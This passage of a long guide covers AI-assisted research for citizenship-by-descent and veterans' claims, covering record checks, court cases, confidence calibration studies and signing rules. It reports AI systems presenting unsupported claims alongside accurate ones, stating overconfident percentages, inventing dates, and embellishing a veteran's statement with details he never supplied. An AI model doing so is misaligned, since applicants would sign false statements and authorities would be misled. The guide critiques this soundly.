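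She goes back to the 1891 census and finds two boys called James, both aged nine. One lives in Chatham with Thomas and Margaret, the other twenty miles away with Thomas and Mary. The baptism record belongs to the second boy. Leaving it out was the right decision, and there is now a proper reason to record in the log.

None of these percentages belongs in Ellen's application, because the inputs are rough guesses. Each percentage also applies to only one identification, and the chance that a whole line of descent is correct has to be calculated separately. The percentages can help Ellen decide what to look for next. Another detail that few men share would help more than a second record that repeats the same age.

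### Fagan v Victoria

The Federal Court of Australia worked through the same problem, without the arithmetic, in *Fagan v State of Victoria* (2025). The Wadawurrung people of southern Victoria had made a native title claim, and membership of the group required biological descent from John Robinson, born around 1846. John Clarke and Vicki Couzens said they descended from Robinson through his son William, born in 1870, but the people bringing the claim disagreed. The judge had to decide whether William was the father of two brothers, John Couzens, born in January 1893, and Nicholas Couzens, born in February 1902. John Couzens's birth certificate named no father.

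Unlike in *Murray*, nobody suggested that the documents did not exist. Most were letters and reports from the board that controlled Framlingham, an Aboriginal station where the boys' widowed mother, Harriet Couzens, lived. Between January and May 1892 the board's secretary, the Reverend F. A. Hagenauer, wrote repeatedly about a man staying with her without permission, whom he called "W. Robinson", "Williams Robison", "Willie Robertson", "Roberts" and "Young Robertson".

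The judge first decided that the different spellings all referred to one man, because the letters referred to one another and concerned the same complaint about the same household within a few months. One letter also used two of the spellings for plainly the same person. The judgment keeps each spelling in quotation marks because the other side argued that the differences pointed to different men. If someone had changed them all to Robinson beforehand, the court could not have tested that argument.

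Three separate accounts described the man and Harriet as a couple, and one reported her saying that she meant to marry him. John was born a little over nine months after a visit by Hagenauer in April or May 1892.

The last step was to connect this man to John Robinson's son, William. The names fitted, and William was in his early twenties, which suited "Young Robertson". A report also said the man had a father of mixed descent and a white mother, as William did. The judge found these details "sufficiently specific and numerous" to make the identification likely.

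The opponents pointed out that Robinson was a common name in the area and listed several other men. The judge checked them and found that Sam and Henry Robinson lived at Framlingham with permission, so neither was the trespasser in the letters. A William Roberts, aged 40 in 1881, would have been about 51, which is not young. A namesake whom the evidence rules out does not increase the number of wrong men who fit in the calculation. The judge held that listing people with the same surname was not enough to defeat the inference.

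The evidence about Nicholas was weaker. A 1902 report named the father as "Wm. Robinson" without giving a source, and a 1904 memorandum placed William mainly at Framlingham. The judge conceded that nobody could be certain William was there in 1901, when Nicholas was conceived. The judge still found it more likely than not that William was the father, though a genealogist would probably want more evidence.

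Ages in records can also be unreliable. The 1904 documents from a criminal case against William list his age as 31, but he was 34. Both sides accepted that it was the same man, but a search for his exact age would have missed him.

The court considered who had written the records. The judge accepted that Hagenauer was trying to remove people from the station and had great power over Harriet, but found that this gave Hagenauer no reason to misdescribe this particular relationship. The court also examined family memory. Some of the family had grown up believing that Harriet's husband, James Couzens, was John's father, but he had died in 1887, more than five years before John's birth. William's half-sister had denied any relationship with the Couzens family. The judge thought she might have had other reasons for saying so, since the family reportedly despised William.

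Clarke and Couzens won on the balance of probabilities, which is also the Canadian standard, but they had to argue the point at a hearing with lawyers on every side. In a paper application, nobody is there to answer the officer's doubts, so Ellen should look for other James Doyles who could fit the records before she submits it.

### The form the authority accepts

By now Ellen may have found the right entry for the right man, but in a form the authority won't accept. Even a perfect image fails this check if she downloaded it from a genealogy site. Genealogy Quebec, which sells access to such a database, describes its service as a way to locate the record before getting a certified copy.

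For Canada, the document must come from the original authority and clearly show who issued it. A parish secretary's photograph of a register page may show only handwriting. The Association of Canadian Archivists reports that IRCC will accept a seal, stamp, signature or covering letter where an institution normally adds one. Ellen should keep the covering letter with the image and send both. The copy also has to be in color, and Moosapeta warns that a black-and-white scan can now get a valid application flagged.

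IRCC doesn't require certified copies, but Moosapeta recommends paying for one when names or dates differ between records, such as Marie in one and Mary in another, or birth years three years apart. The applicant also has to explain the difference with a marriage certificate, a name-change record or a written note.

An assistant that knows one country's rules can easily apply them by mistake to an application in another country. In Canada, an email from an archive is enough to show that it found nothing. Under the US regulation, an applicant who is missing a required document is presumed ineligible. If the record doesn't exist, the applicant needs an original statement on government letterhead explaining why, with some exceptions for foreign records. They must also submit secondary evidence, such as church or school records. If that doesn't exist either, they need affidavits from at least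 two people with direct personal knowledge of the event. This isn't possible for an event as old as a birth in 1881, because nobody alive has direct knowledge of it.

### How much checking is enough

Checking sources fully takes time, most of it spent waiting. Ellen's searches ran from early September to mid-November, and the accounting firm BDO Canada finds that requests for older records take longer than others. But CIC News reported in October that the wait for proof of citizenship was 34 months. Two more months before filing is a short delay if it avoids a problem that might surface nearly three years later.

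The archives also bear part of the burden, which they did not choose. According to the Association of Canadian Archivists, IRCC has said it does not expect archives to meet requests beyond their capacity. An assistant should therefore do everything it can online first and combine Ellen's questions for each archive into one request.

A lighter check is defensible when a mistake would do no harm, as with leads. If the assistant suggests six parishes where James's parents might have married, Ellen doesn't need to verify all six before looking at the nearest one. Background reading that will never appear in the application can also go unchecked, provided the assistant labels it as unverified so that it doesn't end up in a letter later.

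Some records pass most of the checks when they arrive. If the Massachusetts registry sends Ellen her own birth certificate, it exists, she has seen it, and it comes from the right body. She only has to read it for typing errors. Military records usually carry a service number, which can quickly distinguish between two men with the same name.

Applicants should be wary of copying the way automated systems save effort. The system that Shi and colleagues built starts with a quick check and runs a more thorough one only if the first doesn't confirm the reference. That makes sense for a reference list with hundreds of entries, but a wrong record that passes the quick check gets no further scrutiny. The baptism of the wrong James Doyle would have passed an existence check. A citizenship file contains perhaps ten records, so Ellen can put every record that supports a birth or a parent-child link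 through all five checks.

Certificates that look straightforward need checking too. Francis Doyle was not a rare name in Massachusetts in the early twentieth century, and the registry will send a genuine certificate for whichever Francis Doyle she asks for. She should compare the parents on it with those on James's marriage record, including the mother's maiden name.

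## Telling the user and the authority how strong the evidence is

If the assistant summed up these checks by writing that James was "probably born in Chatham", Ellen couldn't tell what the doubt was about. It might concern a page number that nobody has looked up, a digit that is hard to read, or a birthplace that Francis knew only from family stories. She would need to do something different in each case.

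### What "probably" can hide

If the doubt is whether a source exists, someone has to look for it, which an archivist with the register open can do in minutes. If the source exists but someone may have misread it, Ellen needs a sharper image or a comparison with the clerk's other writing. A source can also be genuine and legible and still not prove the conclusion. James's death certificate has this problem, and a better copy won't help, so Ellen needs another record or a good argument.

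A general hedge also fails to show progress. If the assistant still writes "probably" after the archive has sent the page, its wording doesn't show Ellen that the page's existence is no longer in doubt.

An AI assistant can mix supported and unsupported statements in one answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a case from work on that paper with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The model presented accurate tables from the result files together with three unsupported statements about how the study worked, and nothing in the wording distinguished them. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to state the doubt next to each fact instead of once for the whole answer.

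### Labels that report what someone did

Four labels are enough for most files:

| Label | When to use it | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in image | The user or the assistant has read the page itself | The reading of a hard word, the identity of the person, or the information in the record |
| Seen in index only | Someone has found an index entry or a typed copy, but not the page | All of the above, and the indexer's copying |
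| Inferred | No record states the fact, but it follows from records named beside it | The reasoning, or the records it starts from |
| Not found | A search in the log did not find it | It may exist elsewhere or under another spelling |

A fact that the assistant remembers only from training qualifies for none of these, so the assistant leaves it out of the application until someone finds it in a source.

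The labels describe actions, which another person can check, unlike "high confidence". The assistant should give the file name or web address with each label, because chat systems do not always run the searches they are told to run. Sánchez similarly distinguishes a citation, which is only a claim in the model's output, from a "receipt", which a third party can follow to the evidence, so a link that Ellen cannot open is not a receipt.

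Here is a summary of James's birth without labels:

> According to the records, James was likely born in or near Chatham, New Brunswick, around 1881, but some details may be wrong and should be checked independently.

And here is one with them (the details are invented, like the rest of the case):

> Three records put James's birth in New Brunswick. The 1891 census lists him there, age 9, with Thomas and Margaret (seen in image). His marriage record of June 1907 gives Chatham and the same parents (seen in image). It seems to give his age as 27, a year or two too old, but the second digit is unclear. His death certificate gives New Brunswick (seen in image), but Francis supplied that and could only have heard it from the family. The ages in the census and on the death certificate put his birth between April 1881 and March 1882 (inferred). A James Doyle, 21, crossed into Maine in 1903 (seen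 in index only), but he may be someone else. The parish did not find a baptism (not found), and three months of its pages are missing.

The second version is longer, but Ellen can act on it because she knows which digit to look at and which entry to leave out for now. It also has no general warning at the end, because each doubt is next to the fact it affects.

### How doubts add up along a line of descent

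If each of Ellen's four propositions (James's birth in Canada and the three parent-child links) is 95% likely and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are true is:

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

To be 95% sure of the whole line, she would need each proposition to be about 98.7% likely, since 0.987⁴ ≈ 0.95. The risk of error in each would have to fall from 5% to about 1.3%.

Something similar happens when models have to connect facts from several documents. Sánchez gave six leading models a folder of made-up financial papers and 41 questions, each designed to require two to five linked look-ups. With irrelevant papers mixed in, the models answered 92% to 100% of the two-step questions correctly but only 38% to 71% of the five-step ones. Only seven questions had five steps, and the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the decline matters more than the exact figures.

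The 81% is calculated as if errors were independent, but in a family line they often aren't. If Ellen orders the certificate of the wrong Francis Doyle, she loses both the link from James to Francis and the link from Francis to Robert. The table keeps every proposition at 95% and changes only how the errors are related.

| How the errors are related | Chance that the whole line is right |
|---|---|
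| No two ever occur together | 80% |
| All independent | 81% |
| The two links through Francis fail together, the rest independently | 86% |
| All four fail together | 95% |

So shared errors between propositions make the line somewhat safer than simple multiplication suggests, provided that the 95% figures are right. But shared errors within the evidence for one proposition make that proposition less certain than the number of records suggests. Ellen has three records of James's birthplace. If each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But James probably told the clerk his birthplace when he married, and Francis probably learned it from James. If those two records both rest on James's account, all three would be wrong 1% of the time. The 1891 census is more valuable than either, because it dates from James's childhood and the information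 probably came from his parents.

Matching answers from two assistants are not independent evidence either. Sánchez found that the six models tended to fail on the same questions, although the strength of the pattern depended heavily on the grading.

An overall percentage also doesn't show which proposition needs better evidence. A line with four propositions at 95% each comes to 81%, and so does a line with three at 98% and one at 86%. The first family could only improve its case a little at a time, while the second should look for one more record to support its weakest proposition. Telling Ellen that her three links are well documented and that the weak point is James's birth, for which she has no record from the time, is therefore more useful than giving her a percentage. The whole line cannot be more likely to be true than its weakest proposition. Canadian officers are also told to assess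 each requirement separately.

### Whether a model's stated confidence is reliable

An assistant will give a percentage if Ellen asks for one, but how reliable it is depends on the model and the task. In Sánchez's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of 90% or higher for nearly all its answers. With the irrelevant papers present, those answers had an average stated confidence of 98% and were right 81% of the time. Claude Fable 5 averaged 94% on its answers in that range and was right 89% of the time. The strict grader probably accounts for part of both gaps. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, though under a provisional regrading only about half did. The models had to answer every question, so the test does not show how often they would have abstained.

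Confidence was much further off when a model had to predict its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. After exclusions, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. It did better on the conjectures it was more confident about, settling four of the 17 it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. Predicting a future proof is very different from judging a census entry, but the result suggests that Ellen would do better to ask the assistant which of her four propositions is weakest than to ask how likely each one is. It may be able to identify the weakest even if it can't put a sensible number on any of them.

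The best models did well on a test that included the kind of exact recall a page citation requires. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how sure they were. Some questions asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others for facts a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The score is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. At 90% confidence, a wrong answer scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01.

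Random guesses with an honest 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Within each generation, the larger model always did better, so someone using a cheap or fast version of an assistant should be especially wary of its percentages. (This score also rewards a model for knowing more answers, so it is not a pure measure of how well confidence matches accuracy.)

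Models' overconfidence also depends on how hard the question is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older models and found that they were 88% confident on average but got 79% of answers correct. They were too sure on hard questions and often not sure enough on easy ones. In one task, they guessed a person's age at death and stated the chance that the guess was close enough. In the hardest version, they put that chance at 34%, but only about 10% of the guesses were close enough. If old records follow the same pattern, an assistant will be most overconfident about the faded pages and rare registers where Ellen most needs a warning.

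None of these tests used genealogical records. Until one does, telling Ellen "seen in image" is safer than telling her "95% confident".

### How wording, sources and length affect users

People would interpret even accurate percentages differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI regularly. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that matched its source. One assumed that an assistant reporting very high confidence had already double-checked its answer. An applicant who assumes this may skip checks that her application depends on.

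The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or a percentage, some saw source icons, and some saw nothing extra. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones 3.62. They hardly noticed mistakes, rating correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones, such as advice to water a snake plant every day, 3.63. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the indicators made no detectable difference to their trust. Applicants might pay more attention than the participants, who judged a screenshot and had nothing at stake, but a small badge under an answer seems unlikely to protect them from mistakes.

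In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it explained its answer and whether it gave clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, which is a good reason to show Ellen that two records disagree instead of hiding it in a smooth account. Sources work better if people use them, but they are not always a safeguard. The research review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they support a claim only weakly.

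Words can convey doubt clearly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Their estimates were lowest when the model said "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure". When the researchers selected only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are old, and nobody in the study used an assistant that adjusted its wording this way, but the result suggests that hedges help when they follow real differences in reliability.

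In that study, longer explanations also raised people's confidence without helping them spot errors. If an assistant writes Ellen a page about parish life in New Brunswick, the baptism it cites may look better supported than it is. A short answer with an image of the record attached is safer.

### Do warnings and hedges do any good?

Most assistants already give a general warning that they can make mistakes, and one objection to adding more warnings is that people ignore them. The evidence is mixed. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment that recruited 400 people to test a fixed reminder to verify the advice. On logic questions, people who saw the reminder kept their own answer against bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't see it, and they were no less willing to take good advice. On estimation questions, the reminder didn't reliably improve results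 overall. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect from where a disclaimer appeared, and some of the 52 participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. But the measure looks weak, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who had seen one.

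Ellen will know what to verify if the assistant writes "Compare the second digit of the age with the image", but she won't learn that from a reminder to "verify important information", even if she reads it.

But constant hedging could discourage people with good claims. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people who saw the model's uncertain words highlighted became better at rejecting bad advice on the logic questions. They also seemed to take less of the good advice, though that drop could have been chance, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. If the assistant attaches "may be uncertain" to Robert's birth certificate as well as to James's age, Ellen could decide her whole claim is doubtful and give up. The assistant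 should state plainly that the certificate names Robert's parents and hedge only the facts that are uncertain.

### Can candor weaken an application?

A note explaining a discrepancy can draw an officer's attention to something the officer might have overlooked. Research on how officers respond to such notes is hard to find, so nobody can say how often this happens. But Ellen is sending the records that disagree, and an officer who compares them will see both ages. Canada already expects applicants to explain differences in names and dates. The *Policy Manual* (2025) of US Citizenship and Immigration Services makes everything an applicant submits part of the record, and officers have to weigh each item both alone and together with the rest.

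Training material from RAIO, the agency's refugee and asylum branch, also teaches officers to tell minor inconsistencies from substantial ones. The material concerns asylum cases, which often depend on the applicant's own testimony, so it is only a rough guide to how an officer would treat an age discrepancy in a marriage register.

Genealogists require the explanation, and *A Matter of Standards* (Russell, 2025) applies their rule on conflicting evidence to DNA results too. FamilySearch's *How to Successfully Apply the Genealogical Proof Standard* calls resolving conflicts one of the easiest steps to overlook. According to *Genealogical Proof Standard* (2015), a guide from the genealogical society OBCGS, the written conclusion can be as short as one paragraph, but it should cover the sources and how the researcher resolved any conflict. The guide adds that working on a conflict can turn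 up new information.

The application does not have to repeat every doubt the assistant raised with Ellen. A sensible rule is to explain a difference if an officer could see it by comparing the documents, or if it affects something she has to prove. The baptism of the other James Doyle does not need its own paragraph, because the attached log already shows why she rejected it.

### Two birth years for one man

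Ellen does have to explain the conflict over James's age when he married. He should have been 25 or 26 in June 1907, but the marriage record seems to give his age as 27, which would put his birth in 1879 or 1880.

She first compares the unclear digit with other numbers in the clerk's handwriting and finds that it is a 7. Then she considers whether the record belongs to another man. It probably doesn't, because the parents and birthplace match. The remaining explanation is that one of the records gives the wrong age. The 1891 census is more likely to be right, since a parent probably gave the age when James was about nine. The death certificate matches the census but adds little support, because Francis's information was second-hand.

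To settle the question, she looks up the family in the April 1881 census. It lists his parents and two older children but not him, although a boy born in 1879 or 1880 should have been included.

An assistant might turn all this into "born about 1880". That would hide the conflict and favor the age that the evidence contradicts. The application should set out the disagreement instead:

> James Doyle's age differs between records. The 1891 census gives 9 and his 1951 death certificate gives 69. Together, these mean he was born between April 1881 and March 1882. His marriage record of June 1907 gives 27, which would mean he was born in 1879 or 1880. I believe the age in the marriage record is wrong, because the April 1881 census lists his parents and two older children but not James. The marriage record names the same parents as the 1891 census and gives his birthplace as Chatham, so I believe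 he is the same man. Copies of all four records are attached.

The note leaves out any guess about why James gave the wrong age or whether the clerk misheard him, because Ellen has no evidence for either and her argument doesn't depend on them.

If the 1881 page had not survived, she could still write that the records disagree and that she leans toward the 1891 census. A genealogist might then call the birth year unproven. Her citizenship claim would be much less affected, because all three records that give his birthplace list New Brunswick.

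A conflict over the birthplace would be far more serious. Suppose the 1910 US census listed James as born in Ireland. Ellen would have to find out whether the census taker had recorded another James Doyle, whether a neighbor had answered the questions, or whether the family had emigrated when James was a baby. If she couldn't find out, the assistant should tell her that the first of her four propositions is in real doubt, however strong the evidence for the other three is.

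## Drafting what the applicant signs

An assistant may have drafted the note about James's age, but the "I" in it refers to Ellen. Once she signs the application, the note is her statement, and she has to be able to defend it without the assistant.

### What a signature does

The US immigration rule is the strictest of the relevant rules. Under eCFR's *§ 103.2 Submission and adjudication of benefit requests*, people who sign an application certify under penalty of perjury that the application and all the evidence they submit, either with it or later, are true and correct. If someone signs a form in March and sends in a family history written by a chatbot in June, their signature covers both.

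The Department of Homeland Security's *Signatures on Immigration Benefit Requests* (2026) describes a valid signature as showing that the person knows and approves the contents. It quotes the declaration on one common form, in which signers confirm that they provided or authorized all the information and understand it. An applicant who later says that the assistant wrote a paragraph and nobody read it is admitting that the declaration was false.

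The certification on a Department of Veterans Affairs statement form is less strict, since signers vouch for their statements only to the best of their "knowledge and belief". This suits old events better, but it still doesn't cover a detail the signer never knew.

Ellen has no first-hand knowledge of James's birth in 1881 or 1882, so her letter should name the record behind each fact about it. She can truthfully sign "The 1891 census lists James as born in New Brunswick" even if the census is wrong. "James was born in Chatham" is a stronger claim because its truth depends on where he was actually born.

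The signature also has to be real. USCIS's *Signature Requirements for the Submission of Benefit Requests* (2026), in force since July 10, rules out pasting an image of a signature onto the form. A scan of a page signed by hand is acceptable, and an electronic signature generally counts only when the applicant gives it in a USCIS online account. If the agency notices an invalid signature after accepting the form, it can deny the application and keep the fee. *USCIS Signature Policy Updates* (2026) notes an exception for the US citizenship certificate forms, N-600 and N-600K. An assistant that fills in PDFs should leave the signature line empty on every form.

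### Who supplies the words

| Document | What an assistant may write | What must come from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Names, dates and places copied from records the applicant has seen | Any answer the records don't give, and the signature |
| Covering explanation | A full draft based on the records and the search log | A check of every sentence |
| Applicant's own statement | Questions, a timeline and, where the rules allow, a draft made only from the answers | Every fact |
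| Witness's statement | The same, for the witness | Every fact, from the witness directly |
| Doctor's opinion | An index to the medical file and a neutral question | The opinion and the reasons for it |

An assistant might invent details to avoid leaving a box on a form empty. If the form asks for James's full date of birth, for example, the assistant might enter January 1, 1881, because the box requires a day and a month. Ellen should instead follow the form's instructions for unknown dates and refer to her letter. The assistant should list every box it left blank.

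An assistant can help most with the covering explanation. Its claims rest on documents in the file, so both Ellen and the officer can check each sentence against an attachment. Nobody can check a personal statement that way, because the evidence is the person's memory.

Authorities disagree about how much help with personal statements is acceptable. A New South Wales tribunal that hears tenancy and many other disputes does not allow generative AI to create or alter evidence, including statements and affidavits. Digital Watch's *Generative AI guidance issued by Australia’s New South Wales tribunal* reports that people may still use it to summarize material or prepare a chronology. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) consulted on possible rules for lawyers. According to Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026),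 AI should not even rephrase part of a witness statement. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* reports that the council has since decided to keep working on transparency for trial witness statements and to leave other documents alone.

A ban on rephrasing is hard on people who write poorly or are working in a second language, who may gain the most from an assistant. The argument for the ban is that once a chatbot has reworded a memory, a judge can't tell which words the witness chose. That is a serious problem if the case depends on the exact words, but a small one if a veteran only wants the spelling fixed. Before offering to draft a statement, an assistant should ask which body will read it.

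### Statements from witnesses

VA's form for witnesses is also called a "buddy statement" (Department of Veterans Affairs, *Lay witness statement form*). Under eCFR's *§ 3.159 Department of Veterans Affairs assistance in developing claims*, the witness must know the facts and stick to what a person without special training can observe and describe. For the veteran who hurt his back in a truck accident in Germany, an Army friend could write that he saw the truck in the ditch and that the veteran limped for weeks afterward, but not that the crash had ruptured a disc.

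The assistant has to get the friend's memories from the friend. If the veteran tells it what his friend would remember, the friend's statement will only repeat the veteran's own account. Even honest statements can look suspicious if the same assistant drafts both, because they may share phrases that neither man would use. It is better to leave the friend's wording alone, even where it is clumsy.

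### The doctor's opinion

A "nexus letter" is a medical opinion that links a veteran's condition to service. Exposed Vet Productions, a podcast, features a provider of such opinions who describes veterans uploading letters that ChatGPT wrote, as a model or as evidence. The speaker recognizes them at once and finds that they miss some of the legal points. (The speaker sells the alternative, of course.)

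Such a letter isn't a medical opinion under VA's rule, which requires the opinion to come from someone qualified by education, training or experience. The rule also accepts sound medical principles from treatises and scientific articles, so an assistant can look for relevant studies, and the veteran can submit them after checking that they exist and support the point.

The assistant can also make it easier for the doctor to read the whole file by preparing an index that shows where each complaint of back pain appears and which years have none. In *Bufkin*, a favorable opinion counted for less because the physician had not seen the military or medical records. The index should come with the question "What probably caused this?" and no draft answer.

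The veteran may not need to buy a medical opinion. VA must arrange an examination or obtain an opinion if the claim file lacks enough medical evidence to decide but contains competent evidence of a current disability or lasting symptoms, establishes that something happened in service, and indicates that the two may be connected. Treatment after service can be enough to indicate the connection. The event in service will be the hardest for this veteran to establish because his service records probably burned, so his own statement and the 1957 letter home deserve more effort than a paid medical letter.

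An assistant should never edit a medical form that a doctor has completed, even to fix a typo. VA has been developing a tool to look for signs of fraud in these forms, such as gaps in the signature block or an examiner more than 100 miles away. Task & Purpose's *VA responds to worries about new focus on ‘telltale signs’ of fraud* quotes a veterans' advocate who points out that honest telehealth appointments would fail the distance test. Although VA promised that the effort would not reduce or deny anyone's claim, the doctor should still make any correction.

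### Chip's claim

The War Horse, a military news site, reported on a Marine Corps veteran of Vietnam who asked to be identified only as Chip. He is a former software developer of about 80. In 2025, he entered his symptoms of PTSD and of a cancer related to Agent Orange into ChatGPT and asked it to write the narrative for a supplemental claim. He proofread the narrative several times and submitted it. About six weeks later, VA gave him a 100% disability rating, which added $2,000 a month to his payments.

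Chip did the important things right. He read the draft more than once, and because the symptoms were his own, he was the best person to notice a mistake. His case shows that a claim containing a narrative written by a chatbot can succeed.

It is very weak evidence that the narrative helped. VA presumes that service caused certain illnesses, including some cancers linked to toxic exposure. If Chip's cancer was one of them, he didn't have to prove the medical link, and a plain list of diagnoses might have worked as well. The article doesn't quote the narrative, so readers can't judge its quality.

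Some rough numbers show how little one approval can prove. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that ChatGPT narratives raise the chance of approval from 60% to 70% or that they make no difference. After one approval, the probability that they help is:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6) ≈ 54%

It was 50% before. The true figures are unknown, and veterans whose chatbot narratives failed are less likely to appear in a news story.

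An approval doesn't prove that everything in the narrative was accurate, either. The War Horse reported in spring 2026 that VA's own three-month figures put accuracy at about 94% for individual medical issues and 84% for whole claims, so roughly one claim in six had an error. In November, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* that VA employees had complained that an automated review tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A denial would also have been weak evidence about Chip's narrative. The same War Horse article describes a Navy veteran, John Cordle, who got three denials before the Board of Veterans' Appeals approved his claim.

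### Details that nobody supplied

Suppose the veteran with the bad back tells an assistant this (he and his words are invented):

> It was 1957, in Germany. Winter, I think. I was in the back of a truck and it went off the road. I hurt my back and was in the Army hospital about two weeks. It's bothered me ever since.

He asks for a compelling statement and gets this:

> On a freezing January night in 1957, our two-and-a-half-ton truck hit black ice and rolled into a ditch. I felt something snap in my lower back. For two weeks I lay in an Army hospital, unable to stand, and I have not had a day without pain since.

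The draft includes details he never mentioned: January, the night, the ice, the size of the truck, the ditch, the snap and being unable to stand. It also turns "bothered me ever since" into almost seventy years of daily pain, which a single doctor's note from 1975 could contradict. If the records center finds that he was admitted to the hospital in March, not January, VA has a reason to doubt the parts he does remember.

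Proofreading may not catch these added details, because each one is plausible. A man who was in the truck may well accept that the road was icy, and after reading the draft several times, he may no longer be sure which parts he remembered. The false statements about the Perez-Castillo children were easier to spot because the family knew the children's ages.

A safer method starts with an interview. The assistant asks open questions, one at a time, and saves the answers in the veteran's own words. "What happened to the truck?" is a good question, while "Was the road icy?" puts ice in his head. Then it drafts from the answers alone and marks what is missing:

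> In 1957, while I was serving in Germany, I was in the back of an Army truck that went off the road. I think it was winter. [Month? Where was the truck going?] I hurt my back. [Where exactly? What did it feel like?] I was in an Army hospital for about two weeks. [Which one?] My back has bothered me ever since. [How often? What can't he do?]

The brackets are questions for him, and all of them have to be gone before he signs. He can answer some from memory. He may be able to answer others from the letter home, in which case the statement should mention the letter, so that VA doesn't mistake something he read last week for a memory. For the rest, a sentence like "I don't remember the month" is fine.

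In the last step, the read-back, the assistant shows the applicant one sentence at a time and asks how he knows it, because it is too easy to say yes to "Is this right?" The assistant then removes anything he can't connect to an answer or a document.

This version is duller than the one with the black ice, and he might worry it is less persuasive, but answering the questions in brackets often produces better material. If he remembers the driver's name, the statement gains a detail someone can look up, and perhaps a witness.

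### Telling the authority about the assistant

The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy grew out of a 2024 ethics panel at RootsTech, a large family history conference. The principles that the National Genealogical Society adopted in May 2025 cover accuracy, disclosure, privacy, education and compliance with laws and contracts. Under the disclosure principle, genealogists should say when AI "materially influences" what they create or change, "as context requires". Using AI to draft a letter or transcribe a register counts, though using it to spell-check the letter presumably doesn't.

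The Board for Certification of Genealogists is among the endorsers of the Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy's *Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Genealogy* (2026). Under the guidelines' position on images, which covers pictures of records as well as family photographs, people should label an AI-altered image and treat it as illustration, never as proof of identity, time or place. So when Ellen can't read the mother's name in a register, a sharper photograph from the parish is new evidence, but an AI-sharpened copy is not, because the tool may have drawn the missing strokes itself.

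The coalition's principles are voluntary, but some authorities have binding rules. Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions on visas and benefits, issued a direction on August 20, 2026. It sets out when people must verify, explain or disclose their use of AI (Administrative Review Tribunal, *New Generative AI Practice Direction available*, 2026). Experts who use AI have to declare it in their reports to the tribunal, according to the Australian law firm Moray & Agnew (2026).

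An appeals board at the US Department of Labor requires parties who submit AI-generated material to confirm that it is not fictitious, and provides a model note for them to sign. It can dismiss an appeal over fabricated material, whether a person or a machine made it up. *I'm Sorry, I Just Hallucinated!*, by CLINIC, a Catholic network of immigration legal programs, describes a US immigration court policy memo that relies instead on existing conduct rules. Those rules already punish lawyers who knowingly or recklessly offer false evidence.

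An assistant should look up the authority's current rule instead of assuming that one exists, or that none does. If IRCC's instructions don't ask about AI when Ellen files, she can still add a line to her letter:

> I used an AI assistant to organize my search log and draft this letter. I have compared every statement in it with the attached records.

The second sentence is the one that matters to an officer, and she can only write it if she has done the comparison.

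### Private papers

In the case involving the invented "Horleston" decision, the Upper Tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to an "open source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain. A lawyer who does this breaches client confidentiality and gives up legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice secret. The judges contrasted ChatGPT with closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

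The description of the technology is imprecise. ChatGPT isn't open source in the usual sense, and an uploaded letter doesn't appear on a public web page. What happens to the letter depends on the product, the account and its settings, and Copilot also comes in versions with different terms. But the legal conclusion is a good reason for any adviser to keep client papers out of consumer chatbots. Ellen could also lose privilege if she pastes in a letter from her own lawyer.

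Ellen may share her own papers as she likes, but her file also contains other people's. Church News' *Researchers provide genealogists and members guidelines for responsible AI use* (2026) reports that Steve Little of the National Genealogical Society tells people to ask, before uploading anything, how long the company keeps the data and how it will use it. Katherine Borges, another member of the coalition, warned against uploading DNA match lists and data about living people, because nobody can retrieve that information once it is uploaded.

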